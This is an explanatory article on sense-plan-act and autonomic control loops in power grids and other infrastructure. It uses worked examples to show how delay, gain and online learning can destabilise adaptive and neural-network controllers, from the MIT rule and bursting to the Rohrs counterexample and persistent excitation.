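# Autonomic Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems and the Safety of Learning Within Them

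## How sense-plan-act loops run infrastructure

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that networked computers measure and steer. Examples include power grids, water networks, district heating, chemical plants and aircraft. In a sense-plan-act loop, instruments measure the process, software computes a response, valves, motors or switches carry it out, and the instruments measure again. The loop is autonomic if it runs without waiting for a person to approve each pass. The term comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature.

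Most such loops are simple, like the one in a household thermostat. Infrastructure depends on large numbers of them, stacked so that slow loops set targets for fast ones. Engineers wrote nearly all of their behaviour by hand, but researchers and some operators have begun to add learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. The safety of these components depends a good deal on where they sit in the loop and whether they keep changing once in service.

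### One cycle through a power grid

The electricity grid is a good first example because much of its control depends on one number, its frequency. Every large generator on a synchronous grid turns in step with the others, so NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, treats each such grid as one large machine. The machine's speed is the frequency, nominally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. It falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply and rises when they draw less. Organisations called balancing authorities therefore keep the frequency near 60 hertz by matching supply to demand, each in its own area.

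Each control cycle starts with sensing. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system polls meters across a grid operator's area, usually every two to six seconds according to NERC. The meters measure the frequency, the output of each generator and the flow on each tie-line (a high-voltage connection to a neighbouring area). The system collects the readings one after another, so they are never quite simultaneous, but NERC considers them good enough for balancing.

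Software then turns the readings into a state estimate, a best guess at the condition of the process from imperfect sensors. For the whole network that means fitting a model of the lines and transformers to a mass of noisy, partly redundant measurements, so that a faulty meter stands out against its neighbours. For balancing, everything boils down to a single quantity in megawatts, the area control error or ACE:

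$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S) - I_{ME}$$

Here $NI_A - NI_S$ is the actual net flow out of the area minus the scheduled flow, and $F_A - F_S$ is the actual frequency minus the scheduled frequency. The bias $B$ converts a frequency deviation into the megawatts that the area must contribute to correct it. $B$ is negative and measured in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, which is why the equation includes a factor of 10. The last term corrects for metering error and should be close to zero.

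In an example from NERC, an area with a bias of −50 MW per 0.1 Hz has bought 300 MW from its neighbours, but 310 MW is flowing in, and the frequency is 60.01 Hz. Inward flows count as negative, so the flow term is −310 + 300 = −10. The frequency term is −10 × (−50) × 0.01 = +5. ACE is therefore −5 MW, which means the area should generate 5 MW more. This will push an already high frequency higher, but the area is drawing 10 MW more than it bought, and its duty to help lower the frequency offsets only 5 MW of that excess.

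Planning at this speed is simple. A program called automatic generation control (AGC) computes the error and signals the plants on balancing duty to offset it. Some versions send raise and lower pulses, and others send a new target in megawatts. To raise output, a plant opens a steam or water valve slightly, and the turbine pushes harder on its shaft. The meters pick up the change, and the cycle repeats within six seconds, the longest interval that NERC allows between calculations of ACE. Operators leave some errors uncorrected, and whether 5 MW is worth correcting depends on the performance standard that the area has to meet.

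### Feedback, gain, delay and stability

Feedback means that a system measures the result of an action and uses the measurement to determine its next action. A lamp on a timer has no feedback because it switches on at six whether or not it is dark.

Gain is how strongly a controller reacts to a given error. Each conventional generator has a governor, which feeds more energy to the turbine when the shaft slows. Engineers set the governor's gain through a parameter called droop. With a small droop, a slight fall in frequency causes a large rise in power.

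Delay is the time between a change in the process and the response to it. In the AGC cycle, it includes the polling interval and the time a plant takes to change its output. A loop is stable if disturbances die out instead of growing. High gain removes errors quickly, but combined with delay it can leave a controller still correcting an error that has already gone. NERC warns that faster response on a grid is not always better, because fast-acting resources can end up bouncing in opposite directions.

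The governor is a local controller, a fast, simple controller next to the equipment that holds one quantity near a target. It works from the local frequency alone. AGC is a supervisory controller, a slower one that sets the local controllers' targets. Similarly, in a chemical plant, a local controller holds the temperature of one vessel by moving one valve, and a supervisory controller sets the target temperature. If the link between them fails, the local controller can keep using the last target it received. Fallback controllers are similar in that they are simple, trusted controllers that take over when the process crosses a limit.

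The split works only if the slow layer does not undo the fast layer's response, and the bias term in ACE exists largely to prevent that. Suppose a generator fails elsewhere on the grid and the frequency drops by 0.1 Hz. Governors in an unaffected area raise their output by 50 MW, and the extra power flows out over the tie-lines. If AGC used only tie-line flows, it would compute 50 MW of over-generation and lower the plants' output during the emergency. With a bias of −50 MW per 0.1 Hz, the frequency term is −50 MW, which cancels the +50 MW from the tie-lines, so AGC leaves the plants' output unchanged.

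The cancellation depends on the bias matching the area's real response, which engineers can only approximate. According to NERC, early research found it better to set the bias too large than too small. So even a supervisory controller that does no learning depends on a model of the layer beneath it, and responds incorrectly if that model is inaccurate enough.

### The layers by speed

The sudden loss of a generator, which NERC describes as a daily occurrence, triggers the layers in order. At first, the spinning masses of the remaining generators give up some of their stored energy. This inertia slows the fall in frequency without any controller. Solar farms and batteries connect through inverters, which are power electronics with no spinning mass behind them. They may contribute no inertia unless their makers emulate it with a sensing and control loop, which NERC says they do "to varying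 degrees of success".

Governors respond next. In NERC's trace of one event on the western North American grid, the frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss, then partly recovered and settled below its starting value, because governors stop a fall without fully reversing it. AGC brings the frequency back to nominal over the following minutes. If the frequency falls too far despite these controls, under-frequency relays disconnect blocks of customers.

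NERC's figures, together with the customary ones for short-circuit relays, synchronised sensors and dispatch, give roughly this picture:

| Layer | What it does | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Short-circuit relays | Detect a fault and signal a breaker to open | Tens of milliseconds |
| Under-frequency relays | Disconnect customers when frequency reaches a set value | Fractions of a second to seconds |
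| Governors | Adjust each generator's power as frequency changes | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Synchronised sensors | Supply time-stamped voltage and current measurements | Commonly 30 or 60 samples a second |
| SCADA and AGC | Scan the area, compute ACE, move plants | Scans every 2–6 seconds; effect over 1–10 minutes |
| Economic dispatch | Choose the cheapest workable set of plant outputs | Commonly every 5 minutes |
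| Reserve management | Put capacity in place for the next failure | 10 minutes to hours |

The bands are approximate, and they overlap. NERC puts governor action at milliseconds to seconds in one place and lists frequency response at 10 to 60 seconds in another, presumably because the first figure describes the device and the second describes the period when its contribution matters. An even slower loop corrects accumulated clock error. If a grid runs at 60.002 Hz for ten hours, an electric clock driven by it gains 1.2 seconds.

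The synchronised sensors, called phasor measurement units, stamp every reading with satellite time and so avoid SCADA's problem of readings that are slightly out of sync. They measure the grid but do not control it. Economic dispatch is the layer most like planning in the ordinary sense. It takes the state estimate, the prices generators have offered and a forecast of demand a few minutes ahead, solves an optimisation problem, and issues targets for the plants.

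People can plausibly intervene from the AGC layer upwards, where a dispatcher can override a target, call a neighbouring grid operator or bring on a reserve plant. A relay acts too quickly for anyone to intervene, so its designers have to get its behaviour right in advance.

### Where the designs came from

The phrase "sense-plan-act" comes from robotics. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes the view that dominated the field until the mid-1980s. A sensing system builds a model of the world, a planner uses the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carries out the plan. Information flows only in that order. Researchers put nearly all their effort into modelling and planning because executing a plan seemed easy, much like running a computer program.

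Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, is the standard example of a sense-plan-act system. Lecture slides from Politecnico di Milano (2018) list the objections to it: perception took too long, the planner assumed a complete model of the surroundings, and the system could not respond in real time. Gat adds two faults in the scheme itself. The world may change while the planner is working, which invalidates the plan. And when one step turns out unexpectedly, the robot still executes the later steps, in a situation they were never meant for. Robotics laboratories called this "running researcher syndrome", after the person who had to chase the robot and hit its stop button.

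In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed building a robot's control system from layers of complete behaviours, instead of a chain of functions that must all exist before the robot can move. The bottom layer avoids contact with objects. The next one wanders about, the one above that heads for places that look reachable, and higher layers build maps and eventually reason about objects. Builders debug the bottom layer thoroughly and then never alter it. A higher layer can act only by replacing signals in the layers below, so if it is late with an answer, the lower layers keep producing sensible but simpler behaviour. This makes a slow planner tolerable, which matters well beyond robots.

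The approach was quick, but progress on it then stalled. Gat describes its high point as Herbert, a robot that looked for soda cans in an office and has no recorded instance of completing the whole task flawlessly. One difficulty was that higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low layer could force a redesign of the whole system. Another was the reluctance to store information. A robot that steers by sonar and has no memory can hit a wall it detected a moment earlier if the echo bounces away from the sensor.

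Around 1990, at least three research groups, working more or less independently, arrived at the same compromise. Gat calls its parts the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator. The controller runs tight feedback loops from sensors to actuators and keeps almost no memory. The sequencer chooses which of those loops should be active and tracks what has happened so far. The deliberator does slow work that involves predictions, such as planning.

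Gat's rules for the controller would suit a control engineer in any industry. Each pass must finish within a small fixed time, any stored state must soon expire, and the algorithm may fail as long as it reliably detects its own failures. The last rule is the most interesting because the slower layers can then respond to those failures.

The textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* describes the general form, in which each layer treats everything below it as a virtual body that supplies observations and takes commands. Lower layers run faster and plan over shorter horizons. Grid engineers built a very similar hierarchy, with governors at the bottom and automatic generation control (AGC) above them, decades before roboticists argued for the idea.

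### IBM's version: MAPE-K

The word "autonomic" entered computing through IBM, which published a manifesto in 2001 warning that software was becoming too complex for people to manage. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out the company's answer, which was to build systems that manage themselves once administrators have given them high-level objectives. The basic unit of such a system is a managed element, such as a database or a printer, paired with an autonomic manager that watches and adjusts it. The manager runs a loop of four stages (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge, so the loop is usually called MAPE-K.

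*A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) describes the stages in detail. Monitoring collects and filters measurements, such as a web server's response time or memory use. On a grid, SCADA does this. Analysis compares the measurements with the goals and determines whether anything needs to change, much as AGC does when it computes ACE.

Planning produces the change, and the survey describes three ways to guide it, using rules, goals or utility functions. Administrators can write rules of the form "when this event occurs and that condition holds, take this action". Such rules are easy to write, but two of them can require incompatible actions, and some conflicts appear only once the system is running. Goals are more general because administrators specify only which states are acceptable, and the manager works out how to reach one. However, goals give no basis for choosing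 between states when every acceptable state is out of reach. Utility functions solve this by scoring each state so that the manager can pick the least bad, but someone has to quantify everything that matters. Economic dispatch is an example of the utility-function approach, with a score based mostly on cost.

Execution carries out the change through effectors, the computing counterpart of valves and switches. Knowledge is whatever the four stages share, often a model of the managed system that the manager updates from sensor data. A manager with a good model can test a change on it first and discard the change if it breaks a constraint. Huebscher and McCann note that the model must mirror the real system correctly, and that changes in the system always take some time to reach the model. If the delay is long and the system changes often, the manager may send out a plan for a situation that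 has passed, which is the same problem Gat complained about in robots.

Slides from IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004) show how the loop handles one fault. A web application server reports that a file it depends on is missing. The monitor stage correlates the event records into a symptom. The analysis stage runs the symptom through a decision tree to find a treatable cause and the best corrective action. The plan stage turns this action into steps, and the execute stage performs them, correcting the path to the file.

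The server with the missing file gets no worse while the loop runs, but a grid that has just lost a generator can. This difference is easy to overlook when applying MAPE-K to infrastructure, though the more careful papers state it. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019), which presents a method for building self-adapting software with formal guarantees, assumes that the surroundings change significantly more slowly than the loop can adapt, and it excludes real-time systems. MAPE-K is therefore a reasonable description of supervisory control, where there are seconds or minutes to spare, but a poor fit for governors and relays.

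In *The Application of Autonomic Computing for the Protection of Industrial Control Systems*, Cox (2011) built a prototype appliance meant to detect anomalies and block controller commands that would disrupt the process. He reports success on a test bed that modelled infrastructure, not on a working plant.

### Where a learned component can sit

These designs don't require learning, and most infrastructure loops don't use it. A governor follows a fixed rule, a relay compares a measurement with a threshold, AGC does the arithmetic shown earlier, and dispatch solves an optimisation problem that people formulated. *A Domain Driven Design Based Reference Architecture for IoT Systems Engineering* (Abuseta, 2026) finds that even in networks of connected sensors, where MAPE-K is popular, many existing loops run on rigid, ad hoc rules or hard-coded scripts.

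When engineers do add learning, they can add it at several points in the loop. On the sensing side, a learned component interprets measurements. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report from the IEEE's committee on relays (PSRC), covers neural networks that detect high-impedance faults, such as a fallen line that draws too little current to trip an ordinary relay. It also covers machine learning that uses synchronised measurements to give early warning of voltage instability, and it classes both as emerging applications.

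Prediction is the more settled use. A model forecasts demand, wind or sunshine, and a conventional planner uses the forecast. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, discusses forecasting and decision support that gives control-room staff real-time insights and recommendations.

A learned component can also plan, proposing targets for the local controllers or a sequence of switching steps. Or it can read sensors and move actuators itself, with no conventional controller in between. Many experimental controllers of this kind are trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

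A learned component's position in the loop determines which safeguards can limit the effects of its mistakes. An operator can reject a bad recommendation. A bad forecast goes into the dispatch calculation, and AGC and the governors absorb some of the resulting imbalance. If the component drives the actuator directly, only the protective relays and any limits the designers have added can stop a bad command.

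Kephart and Chess expected autonomic systems to arrive in stages, first gathering information for administrators, then advising them, and only later acting on lower-level decisions. Grid operators' own accounts of machine learning mostly describe the earlier stages. ERCOT says the techniques have already proved able to improve real-time decisions, while PJM (2024), another large American grid operator, describes explorations and experimentation and says the potential "will not be fully realized overnight". Two operators' descriptions of themselves are limited evidence about control loops in general, but neither suggests that learned components have replaced governors or AGC.

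A component in any of these positions can be frozen, meaning that it stops learning before it goes into service. A frozen forecaster still uses live data to issue a new forecast every few minutes, but the rule that turns inputs into outputs doesn't change, so engineers can test exactly what they will install. But the process being controlled can change. When customers buy heat pumps and electric cars, or a plant closes, the forecaster's training data no longer describe the grid accurately. Operators can occasionally retrain the component and install the new version, but each version is another frozen component that needs its own tests.

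In online learning, a component keeps learning while it controls the process. The oldest form is the adaptive controller, which adjusts its own settings, such as its gain. It can follow a changing process without anyone retraining it. But its actions also influence the data it learns from, which creates a second, usually slower, feedback loop around the original. Because the controller keeps changing, test results may be a poor guide to its behavior even a few days later.

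When several such components act on one process, each is part of the changing environment that the others are learning about. Kephart and Chess warned in 2003 that elements of a computing system that keep adapting to one another are not guaranteed to settle, even when external conditions are steady. Researchers had already observed instabilities by then.

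## Theory: when delay and learning make a loop unstable

Suppose a controller corrects an error by subtracting, at each step, $k$ times the error it measured $d$ steps earlier:

$$e(t+1) = e(t) - k\,e(t-d)$$

Here $k$ is the gain and $d$ is the delay. Suppose the error has been zero for some time when a single disturbance pushes it to 10. With a gain of 0.8 and no delay, each step removes 80% of the remaining error, which falls from 10 to 2, then 0.4, then 0.08.

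If the measurement is delayed by one step, the first correction uses a reading from before the disturbance, which was zero, so the error stays at 10. The second correction subtracts 0.8 × 10 and leaves 2. The third still uses a reading of 10, although the error is now only 2, so it subtracts another 8 and the error becomes −6. The error then swings back and forth for a while and dies out. With a delay of two steps, the controller subtracts 8 three times in a row and takes the error from 10 to −14.

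| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay of 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Delay of 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |

In the bottom row each swing is larger than the one before, and by step 15 the error reaches −32. The gain is 0.8 in all three rows, so the delay alone makes the loop unstable.

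Substituting $e(t) = z^t$ gives the exact limits on the gain $k$, since the error dies out only if every possible $z$ is smaller than 1 in size. With no delay, $z = 1 - k$, so any positive gain below 2 works. With a delay of one step, $z^2 - z + k = 0$. Once $k$ exceeds a quarter, both solutions have size $\sqrt{k}$, so the limit is 1. With a delay of two steps, the limit is about 0.618. For a delay of $d$ steps, it is $2\sin\left(\pi/(4d+2)\right)$, which is only 0.15 when $d = 10$.

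Control engineers usually describe the same effect in terms of phase. A steady oscillation fed into a loop comes back late by some fraction of a cycle. If it comes back half a cycle late, every correction pushes in the wrong direction, and the oscillation grows if the loop's gain at that frequency is above 1.

A learned component can push a loop past its stability limit by adding delay, if it computes slowly, or by adding gain, if it responds more strongly to its input than the old controller did. Even a frozen component can do either. An adaptive controller can also push the loop past the limit gradually while in service, because it changes its own gain.

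### The MIT rule

Adaptive control grew out of autopilot design in the 1950s. An aircraft responds differently to its control surfaces at different speeds and altitudes, so one fixed gain suits only part of its operating range. Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, calls this period the brave era, when engineers had an idea, hacked a system together and flew it without analysis. He counts the 1967 crash of an X-15 rocket plane among the era's disasters. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews a series of methods that looked sound but were not, and he thinks practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control.

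The earliest of these methods is the MIT rule, which Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace to work by Whitaker and colleagues in 1958. The designer writes down a reference model, a set of equations for how the process ought to respond. The error $e$ is the difference between the real output and the model's output. An ordinary feedback controller runs the process, and an outer loop adjusts a setting $\theta$ of that controller:

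$$\dot\theta = -\gamma\, e\, \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta}$$

This is gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks, applied to the squared error. The outer loop uses the derivative to find which direction to move $\theta$ to shrink the error, and the learning rate $\gamma$ determines how fast it moves.

The derivative describes how the error responds to a change in $\theta$ once the process has settled. But if $\theta$ keeps changing before then, the error reflects settings that the controller no longer uses. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the rule can become unstable when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the settings is long enough.

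A stripped-down case makes the connection with delay exact. Let the process multiply a constant input $r$ by the setting $\theta$ and deliver the result $d$ steps later, and let $\theta^*$ be the correct setting. The error is then $r\,(\theta(t-d) - \theta^*)$ and its derivative is $r$. Writing $\tilde\theta$ for $\theta - \theta^*$, the MIT rule becomes

$$\tilde\theta(t+1) = \tilde\theta(t) - \gamma r^2\,\tilde\theta(t-d)$$

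This is the equation at the start of the section, with $\gamma r^2$ as the gain. With a delay of two steps and a learning rate of 0.1, an input of 2 gives a gain of 0.4 and the setting converges, but an input of 3 gives a gain of 0.9 and the setting oscillates with growing swings. The learning rate and the process are the same in both cases. Anderson calls the rule's failures unpredictable, and this dependence on input size is one reason they could have seemed so, since an engineer could have tested the system thoroughly with small inputs without seeing the instability.

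The standard solution is separation of timescales, or making the learning much slower than the process. The process then has time to settle under each new setting, so the measured error reflects that setting, as the gradient calculation requires. However, a slow learner reacts slowly to sudden change, even though it was installed to cope with change.

### A proof with a gap in it

In the 1960s several researchers replaced the gradient with a rule derived from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and never rises. In the simplest case, let $e$ be the tracking error, $\tilde\theta$ the error in one estimated parameter, and $\mu$ the signal that this parameter multiplies:

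$$\dot e = -k_1 e - \mu\tilde\theta, \qquad \dot{\tilde\theta} = \gamma\mu e, \qquad V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\gamma}\tilde\theta^2$$

When we differentiate $V$, the two terms containing $\mu\tilde\theta e$ have opposite signs and cancel, leaving $\dot V = -k_1 e^2$. So $V$ never increases, and under mild conditions the tracking error goes to zero at any learning rate. In continuous time, this appears to repair the MIT rule completely. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that digital versions introduce extra terms, and that rigorous proofs for them typically need small learning rates or other modifications.

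The expression for $\dot V$ contains the tracking error but not the parameter error, so once the process is on target, nothing corrects a wrong parameter estimate. Vernade and colleagues state that the tracking error goes to zero but the parameters need not converge. This is harmless in a perfect model, because the process still does what its operators want, but with a little noise the estimates can drift.

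### Bursting

Anderson's example of what the wandering can lead to uses about the simplest process there is:

$$\dot y + c\,y = b\,u$$

The output is $y$ and the control input is $u$. The controller has to estimate $b$ and $c$, whose true values are both 1. The designer wants disturbances to decay at a rate of 5. Feedback with gain $k$ makes the actual rate $c + bk$, so the controller uses its estimates to solve $\hat c + \hat b k = 5$ for $k$. With correct estimates, the gain is 4 and the closed-loop pole is at −5. The pole is the coefficient of $t$ in the exponent of the loop's response, so a deviation shrinks as $e^{-5t}$ here but would grow if the pole were positive.

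When the output sits at a constant target, $\dot y$ is zero and the equation reduces to $y = (b/c)\,u$, so data from steady operation can determine only the ratio $b/c$. The estimates of $b$ and $c$ fit the data perfectly whether both are 2, both are 0.5 or both are −0.5. If both estimates equal $p$, the controller sets its gain to $5/p - 1$ and the true pole lies at $-5/p$. At $p = 2$ the pole is at −2.5 and the loop is half as fast as intended. At $p = 0.5$ it is twice as fast as intended. At $p = -0.5$ the gain is −11, the pole is at +10, and a deviation grows about 22,000-fold in one unit of time.

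The large swings in output end the instability. They make $\dot y$ nonzero, so $b$ and $c$ can be told apart from the data. Both estimates jump back towards 1, the loop settles, and the next drift begins. A record of such a loop shows long stretches of excellent control interrupted by short bursts of large error. The bursts recur because excellent control keeps $\dot y$ near zero, which lets the estimates drift.

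As $p$ approaches zero from above, the gain becomes enormous. The idealised process in this example remains stable even so, but a real process has some delay and would go unstable before the estimates changed sign.

Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives a discrete-time version caused by a modelling error. The real process is $y(t+1) = \theta_0 y(t) + a + u(t)$, but the designer's model omits the constant disturbance $a$. With $\theta_0 = 1.5$, a target of 1 and $a = 0.9$, the loop has an equilibrium where the output is exactly on target and the estimate of $\theta_0$ is 2.4, which is too high by just enough to compensate for the missing term. Linearising Åström's equations with his learning rate of 0.1 shows that this equilibrium is stable only while $a$ is below about 0.95. Above that, the output makes a large excursion from the target, then returns because the real dynamics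 outweigh the missing term far from the target.

Åström also shows that noise can do the same without any such threshold. Adaptation carries sensor noise into the controller's settings, so the loop behaves like a linear system whose coefficients fluctuate at random. The output of such a system has fat tails, so very large excursions are much more common than under a bell curve. If the coefficients fluctuate strongly enough, the output's variance is infinite. The average error over a quiet month would therefore be a poor predictor of the error in the worst hour of the next month.

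*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves that the problem can arise with any estimator that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, chiefly that it finds the right parameters when the data are clean and varied. To illustrate the construction with made-up numbers, suppose the output is a parameter times an input, and the true parameter is 1. While the input is 0.005, a disturbance of 0.01 raises the output to 0.015. A parameter of 3 would have produced the same output, so the estimate moves to 3. When the input jumps to 1, the estimator predicts an output of 3, but the actual output is 1.

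A smaller disturbance would not have helped, because a smaller input would have hidden the wrong estimate just as well. The size of the burst depends on how far the estimate can stray and how large the input becomes, and it doesn't shrink with the disturbance. This worst case requires a disturbance that happens to look like the effect of a different process, but it shows that keeping disturbances small is not enough to guarantee that bursts won't occur.

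### Persistent excitation and its price

The missing ingredient has a precise definition. Collect the measured signals that multiply the unknown parameters into a vector $w$. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length $T$ and a positive number $\delta$ such that, for every starting time $t$,

$$\int_t^{t+T} w(\tau)\,w(\tau)^{\top} d\tau \;\geq\; \delta I$$

This means that during every window of length $T$, the signals must have appreciable strength in every direction of parameter space. In Anderson's example, $w = (u, -y)$. When the output is steady, $u = y$, so $w$ stays along $(1, -1)$ and has no component along $(1, 1)$. The estimates drifted along $(1, 1)$, the direction in which $b$ and $c$ rise or fall together.

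To excite a process is to disturb it on purpose. A good action has to probe the process to learn about it, but also be cautious to keep it stable. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Feldbaum with stating this dilemma in 1960, under the name dual control. Vernade and colleagues liken it to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning. A grid operator who must hold the frequency at 60 hertz has little reason to want a controller that disturbs the frequency to improve its own estimates.

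Engineers therefore developed methods that work without full excitation. The simplest is to switch off learning when the data aren't informative, or to add a small probing signal only then. A dead zone stops adaptation whenever noise alone could explain the size of the error. Leakage pulls the parameters gently back towards default values. Projection keeps them within a range that the designer knows to contain the true values. If engineers in Anderson's example know that $b$ and $c$ lie between 0.5 and 2, the estimates can still drift along the line, but the pole stays between −10 and −2.5, so the loop stays stable. Normalisation limits the effect of large signals by dividing each update by something like $\alpha + r^2$, so that in the MIT rule the effective gain cannot exceed $\gamma$ however large the input becomes.

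Each of these modifications has drawbacks. Vernade and colleagues note that leakage and projection keep the parameters bounded but can leave a permanent error in the output. Tsakalis finds that the modified algorithms keep every signal finite but may still burst, and that dead zones lose their guarantee when the true parameters change slowly. This last limitation is the most serious, because a slowly changing process is the usual reason for learning online. During a quiet period, the process can change without the change showing in the data, and the accumulated error appears all at once when conditions change.

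### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980 control theorists had proofs of stability for a family of adaptive controllers. The proofs assumed that there were no disturbances and that the designer knew the process's relative degree, which roughly measures how sluggishly the output first responds to the input. Real equipment violates both assumptions, because there is always some fast behaviour that the model omits and some noise in the measurements. Charles Rohrs examined these assumptions in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982). He concluded that engineers could not confidently use any of the algorithms he had considered, because instability "will set in with a high probability".

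The mechanism lies in the learning rule, which in most of these controllers changes a parameter at a rate proportional to the error times a measured signal. Suppose both contain an oscillation at the same frequency, with amplitudes $a$ and $c$ and a phase difference $\phi$. The product of these oscillations has a constant part, $\tfrac{1}{2}ac\cos\phi$. The rule adds this up over time, so the parameter contains a term $\tfrac{1}{2}ac\,t\cos\phi$ that grows for as long as the oscillation lasts. A small, steady ripple can therefore drive a parameter arbitrarily far. Rohrs called this an infinite-gain operator and found one in every algorithm he examined.

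The best-known demonstration appears in the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The process, in the transfer-function notation of control engineering, is

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

The left-hand factor is a simple process much like Anderson's. The right-hand factor is a well-damped response about fifteen times faster, which the designer leaves out. This omission would be ordinary practice and would hardly affect a fixed controller with a sensible gain. The adaptive controller adjusts two parameters to make the process imitate the reference model $3/(s+3)$.

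Rohrs and colleagues gave the controller a target that oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the complete process lags by half a cycle. The controller's parameters grew steadily until the loop became unstable. The loop remained stable when the target oscillated by a similar amount at 8 radians per second. They then held the target constant and added a disturbance at 8 radians per second to the output. The output appeared to settle, but one parameter kept drifting until the loop failed a few hundred time units later. A constant disturbance could also make the loop fail, though it had to be much larger or last much longer. They found no disturbance frequency at which the drift stopped.

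Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues made milder claims in the journal version of their work than in the 1982 conference paper. The conference paper, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths. The journal version used disturbances between 0.1 and 3, and stated that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance. By that rule, instability would take billions of times longer with a disturbance of a few millionths than with one of 0.5. The conference paper rejected the algorithms as serious practical alternatives, while the journal version accepted them where engineers can guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a known stable backup controller.

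In a reply printed directly after the paper, Åström accepted the simulations but disputed the explanation. A constant target provides enough information to determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could end up anywhere along a curve and drift along it. A target that oscillates slowly and strongly enough determines both, which removes the problem. His practical advice was "don't fit a model to bad data".

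Anderson had given part of this answer at the same 1982 conference. Rohrs and colleagues credit his paper with the idea that enough excitation makes the ideal loop exponentially stable, so that it tolerates some modelling error and disturbance. They added that the tolerance might be extremely small, and that the excitation has to be at low frequencies, where the model is accurate. Their experiment supports this, because the oscillation at 16.1 radians per second also excited the loop but made it unstable. The designer's model can never lag by more than a quarter of a cycle, so no choice of its parameters matches the real process at that frequency.

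In his 2005 review, Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. He treats it like the other failures on his list, as an unexpected instability with an explanation and a remedy. That seems the fairer reading today, although the original complaint was correct about the algorithms as originally published. Even in the year of the journal exchange, the two camps were close enough for Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) to write a technical report together, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*.

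Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, observe that most of the early replies were qualitative, held only near a particular operating condition, or depended on excitation. They prove that projection keeps every signal bounded for any target, for a class of omitted dynamics that includes Rohrs's. The proof covers only processes that the designer models with a single state, and it does not rule out very poor control within the bounds.

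### What carries over to neural networks

The limit on gain and delay applies to a neural network as it does to any other controller, because the loop's stability does not depend on how its gain was set. The separation of timescales also applies. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, studies a network that keeps learning alongside a conventional controller. He proves that its weights, the numbers that learning adjusts, converge to a local optimum if the learning rate is below $2/L$, where $L$ is the largest curvature of the function the network minimises.

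The 2 in the limit $2/L$ is the same as in the opening example with no delay, because near the optimum each update multiplies the remaining error by roughly $1 - \gamma L$. Lippi can ignore the delay because he assumes the conventional controller settles the process quickly compared with the learning. If each update took two steps to take effect, the limit in the simplest case would drop from $2/L$ to about $0.618/L$.

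The bound is hard to apply because, according to Lippi, computing $L$ during operation is intractable. Even for his small simulated oscillator, with a network of eight neurons, he caps the size of the gradient instead. Without the cap, the network overreacted to brief transients and made the mechanism chatter. The cap seems a sensible precaution, but it limits how far the weights move in one step, not the learning rate in the theorem.

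Drift carries over to neural networks in a slightly worse form. A network only approximates the behaviour it has to learn, so some error $\varepsilon$ remains even with the best possible weights. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) shows that with this error, the weights can drift indefinitely while the tracking error stays bounded. Classical proofs avoid the problem by assuming that some setting of the controller matches the reference model exactly. Vernade and colleagues compare this to the assumption in reinforcement learning that the best policy lies within the class the algorithm searches. For a network controlling real equipment, the exact-match assumption is at best approximately true, and normally only in the range of conditions that the training data covered.

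The persistent excitation theorem still holds, but its condition becomes much harder to satisfy. *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (2026) describes learning as a descent into a valley. The error falls quickly down the steep walls, and learning stops wherever it reaches the floor, because the tracking error there is zero. Inputs that vary in every direction move the parameters along the floor to the right point. One slow oscillation would be enough for the two parameters in Anderson's example, but a network with a million adjustable weights would need signals that vary in a million independent ways, which no plant provides in normal service.

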